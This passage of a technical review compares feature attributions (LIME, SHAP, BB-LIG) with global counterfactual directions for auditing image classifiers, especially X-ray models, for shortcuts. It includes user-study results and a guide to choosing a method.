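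The clip shows up here because the explanation covers a single scan, not because it uses attribution. If the clip simply adds 2 to the score, its SHAP value is 1.98 on the ten scans that have it and −0.02 on the other 990. The mean absolute value is only 0.04, so a chart of average SHAP values would hide the clip too. A counterfactual search on this patient's scan alone could also find it, if the generator can draw the scan without a clip.

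A flipped prediction wouldn't prove that the direction had changed the right feature either. A longer step along the direction might weaken other evidence enough to flip the prediction for the patient's scan while leaving the clip in place.

Local methods are therefore useful for inputs that a direction fails to flip. For example, Sobieski and Biecek's g-direction for lung lesions left about a quarter of the decisions unchanged. An analyst could sort these scans by how far their scores moved. If a score fell steadily but didn't reach the threshold, the scan may just have started far above it. If the score barely moved, the classifier may be using a feature that the direction doesn't change, and that scan needs its own explanation.

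With thousands of scans, the analyst might prefer to cluster the heatmaps, as SpRAy does, but Delzer and Bender's results suggest that clustering could miss a group as small as the one with clips.

### Building an attribution map from a direction

A direction can also produce a heatmap. Integrated gradients usually starts from a black baseline image. Latent Integrated Gradients, from earlier work on the medical image generator MedXGAN, instead starts from an edited version of the photograph. Bender and colleagues also suggest that counterfactuals could serve as reference points for attributions.

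The MedXGAN approach needs the classifier's gradients, both to train the generator and to compute the attributions. Sobieski and Biecek remove this requirement with black-box latent integrated gradients (BB-LIG), which has four steps:

1. Move the photograph *x* along a global direction until the classifier's predicted probability is close to 0. The resulting image is the baseline, *x′*.
2. Generate *m* images at evenly spaced steps between *x* and *x′*, and score each one.
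3. For each pixel and each pair of neighbouring images, divide the change in the score by the change in the pixel. If the pixel didn't change, use zero.
4. Average these ratios and multiply by the pixel's total change.

For pixel *i*, the formula is

$$\text{BB-LIG}_i(x) = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{f(\tilde{x}^{k+1}) - f(\tilde{x}^{k})}{\tilde{x}^{k+1}_i - \tilde{x}^{k}_i}$$

where *x̃ᵏ* is the *k*-th image on the path. The published pseudocode differs from this. It replaces each ratio with the next one instead of adding them, so only the last pair of images would count. Anyone who reuses the method should check which version their code follows.

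In Sobieski and Biecek's example, the direction removes a smile. A plain map of the differences between the original and edited images also includes the hair clip, eyes and nose. The BB-LIG map emphasises the teeth and the tip of the nose and is almost blank elsewhere. When they used a black baseline with the same approximation, the map was meaningless.

They also compared BB-LIG with plain difference maps on 128 images for each task and report that it did better on every one. The figures for two of the X-ray findings were:

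| Finding | Sparseness, differences | Sparseness, BB-LIG | Complexity, differences | Complexity, BB-LIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 0.533 | 0.757 | 10.335 | 9.671 |
| Atelectasis | 0.560 | 0.852 | 10.254 | 9.258 |

Sparseness is higher when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. Complexity is the entropy of the map, which is lower when the attribution is less spread out. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the spread of the atelectasis maps fell from the equivalent of 28,400 equally bright pixels to the equivalent of 10,500.

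These results show that BB-LIG's maps are more concise, which is useful. Sobieski and Biecek also take them as a strong argument that BB-LIG helps people understand which changes influence the classifier most, but neither measure involves the classifier, so the results don't measure faithfulness. Squaring every value in a difference map would improve both measures without querying the classifier. For four pixels with differences of 4, 2, 1 and 1, squaring lowers the entropy from 1.21 to 0.82.

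The formula itself gives a reason for doubt. Suppose a pixel changes by the same amount at every step. Each denominator is then (*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*)/(*m* − 1), which is the same for all the terms, so the changes in score simply add up:

$$\text{BB-LIG}_i(x) = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m-1}\cdot\frac{m-1}{x'_i - x_i}\,\bigl[f(x') - f(x)\bigr] = f(x) - f(x')$$

The pixel's own change cancels out. If all the pixels change evenly, each one that changes at all receives the total drop in score, whether it belongs to the teeth or the hair clip. The map therefore loses the completeness of integrated gradients, because 10,000 such pixels would add up to 10,000 times the drop.

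Differences between changed pixels can therefore come only from uneven changes along the path, and the formula can rank these the wrong way round. Suppose there are two steps, and the score falls by 2 in the first and stays level in the second. Three pixels each brighten by 10 in total:

| Pixel | Change while the score falls | Change while it is level | BB-LIG value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 1.25 |
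| B | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Pixel C changes least while the score is falling, yet it gets the highest value. True gradients avoid this problem because they measure the effect of each pixel separately. BB-LIG compares images in which thousands of pixels have changed together, then treats the whole change in score as if each pixel alone had caused it.

A real path is less extreme than this example, and the smile classifier may well use the teeth. But a bright area on a BB-LIG map only suggests where to test. The analyst can restore that area in the edited picture, query the classifier again, and compare the result with the result of restoring an equally large area that is dark on the map.

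*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses a separate dataset of image descriptors instead of pixels. Its scores measure how much each descriptor differs between the original image and the counterfactual. They can be combined into a global explanation, which is easier to read than many heatmaps. Because edits can be entangled, a large change in a descriptor isn't evidence that it affected the classifier.

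### Whether people find shortcuts with these explanations

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when nobody knows what the shortcut is. They trained classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A classifier counted as relying on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into the associated class.

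They then asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
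|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the shortcut model, and only when they had been given a warning. Heatmaps had some effect, as the model's median rating was 3 with them and 4 without any explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating could easily go into use.

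The question participants were asked may have hidden part of the benefit. In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may likewise have noticed the shortcut and not minded it.

Their measurements of the heatmaps show why people might struggle. On X-rays of hands, they compared the maps from four gradient methods with an ideal map that marks only the hospital tag, using a visual similarity index on which values above 0.75 are high. The similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for a classifier that relied on the tag. It was still 0.46 to 0.61 for a classifier that didn't, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the classifier relied on it.

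*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation can reveal an unknown shortcut, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective. However, a person may not notice a difference between explanations even if it is measurable.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues did test counterfactuals, with 240 participants who had to decide which attributes of the invented animals mattered to the network. Each participant used one of three kinds of explanation:

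- a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the network's score
- counterfactuals that showed each animal changing as its score rose or fell
- concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's activations

The counterfactuals closely resemble edits along a global direction, because every edit moved a feature vector along the weights *w* of the final linear layer, which were the same for every animal. The network was invertible, so its feature vectors could be converted exactly back into pictures without a separate generator that might add other changes.

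Even under these favourable conditions, people did about as well with the plain grid as with the counterfactuals. They identified some attributes more accurately with the counterfactuals, and did worse with the concepts than with the grid. So there is little reason to expect a direction to reveal more than a careful look at sorted examples, unless the feature is hard to see in such examples. The experiment had no heatmap group, and its animals would have been a hard test for heatmaps because colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

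Counterfactuals do better in experiments that teach people a task. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues found that people learned to distinguish bird species better when they saw counterfactuals as well as training examples. In *SCOUT* (2020), counterfactual explanations raised learners' average accuracy from chance to 95 percent. SCOUT's counterfactuals are themselves heatmaps, which combine several attribution maps to highlight what distinguishes one class from another. But learning what distinguishes two real classes is a different task from auditing a possibly faulty classifier to find out what it uses.

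Direct comparisons are scarcer. In the bird study by Kazimi and colleagues described earlier, people did much better with DiffEx's edits than with Grad-CAM heatmaps, but only DiffEx gave them the attribute's name. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people used explanations of bird photographs, and some of these explanations let them change an attribute and watch the prediction update. The explanations were mock-ups, so the researchers could control what people saw, but the results can't show how well a real method would do.

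The GLOBE-CE user study compared two kinds of global explanation but did not test attributions. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing. None of these experiments compares LIME or SHAP with a global direction on the same classifier by asking people to find an unknown shortcut, so the choice between them must depend mainly on what each one measures.

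### How to choose

The question matters most:

| Question | Method to start with |
|---|---|
| Which parts of this image affected its score? | LIME or Kernel SHAP on superpixels |
| How should this score be divided among the facts in a record? | SHAP |
| What would change this one decision? | A counterfactual search for that input |
| What single change would alter most decisions? | A global direction with a stated maximum step |
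| Does the classifier use a feature that I already suspect? | Edits that add and remove only that feature, or TCAV |
| Does it use something I haven't thought of? | Images sorted by score, then several directions, then local explanations of the exceptions |

Someone who can only query the classifier can use LIME, Kernel SHAP, GLOBE-CE or GCD. If the classifier returns only decisions, GLOBE-CE still works because its random search only counts how many decisions flip, whereas GCD needs scores to train its proxy. Someone with access to the weights can also use integrated gradients, TCAV and gradient-based counterfactual methods. Those counterfactual methods are usually better than GCD at keeping irrelevant changes out of an edit, so there's little reason to treat a classifier as a black box when its weights are available.

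Attribution and global directions both work well on tabular data, since neither SHAP nor GLOBE-CE needs a generator, and the analyst can compare their results as in the small model above. Heatmaps and edits are both easier to summarise for aligned images, such as portraits, than for everyday photographs. Heatmaps are a poor choice for a property with no particular location, such as blur or a colour tint, whatever the data.

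If the generator's reconstruction gap is nearly as large as the effect of the edits, or the generator was trained on a different kind of image, it's better to use attributions and check them on real images. For instance, the analyst could compare the classifier's scores for scans with and without a marker, which requires suitable scans but no generator.

**Queries.** Attribution costs more with each new image, while the main cost of finding a direction comes only once. Suppose LIME uses 1,000 altered copies per image, and GCD uses 1,024 queries to find a direction and 128 to apply it to an image:

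| Images explained | Queries with LIME | Queries with GCD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,152 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,304 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 129,024 |

GCD seems to need far fewer classifier queries than LIME on a large dataset, but the diffusion model has to generate a new picture for each one, while LIME just greys out parts of an existing picture. GCD therefore saves money when the classifier's owner charges for queries. If queries are free, LIME is the better choice because it takes less computing time.

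Testing random directions as controls can take more queries than the search itself. Testing 100 random directions on 100 images with 128 steps each takes 1.28 million queries. Testing 20 directions on the same images with 16 steps each takes 32,000, which is often enough to show whether random directions flip 5 percent of decisions or 70 percent. The real direction should also be tested with 16 steps so that the results are comparable.

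**Using both.** Attribution is most useful for locating a possible feature, and a direction for testing what happens when that feature changes. For a shortcut that people can see, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmaps on images that contain it, for the class that goes with it. An X-ray classifier might be examined like this:

1. Sort real scans by score and look for anything that differs between the two ends. This costs one query per scan.
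2. Make heatmaps for scans from both classes and note the regions that recur. Suppose a marker in the corner is bright on 25 of 40 scans.
3. Find a direction that adds or removes the marker, for example in the same way as the smile vector. Check that the finished pictures change in no other way.
4. Measure the signed change in score and the flip rate on new scans, in both directions.
5. Make local explanations for the scans whose scores barely moved.

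If removing the marker lowers the "sick" score by 1.1 on average and adding it raises the score by 1.0, the classifier almost certainly uses the marker. If both changes are close to zero on every scan, the classifier probably doesn't use the marker even though the heatmaps highlight it, as with the hospital tag. If the average change is close to zero but some scores change a lot, the marker may matter only for some patients, and the analyst should look at what those scans have in common.
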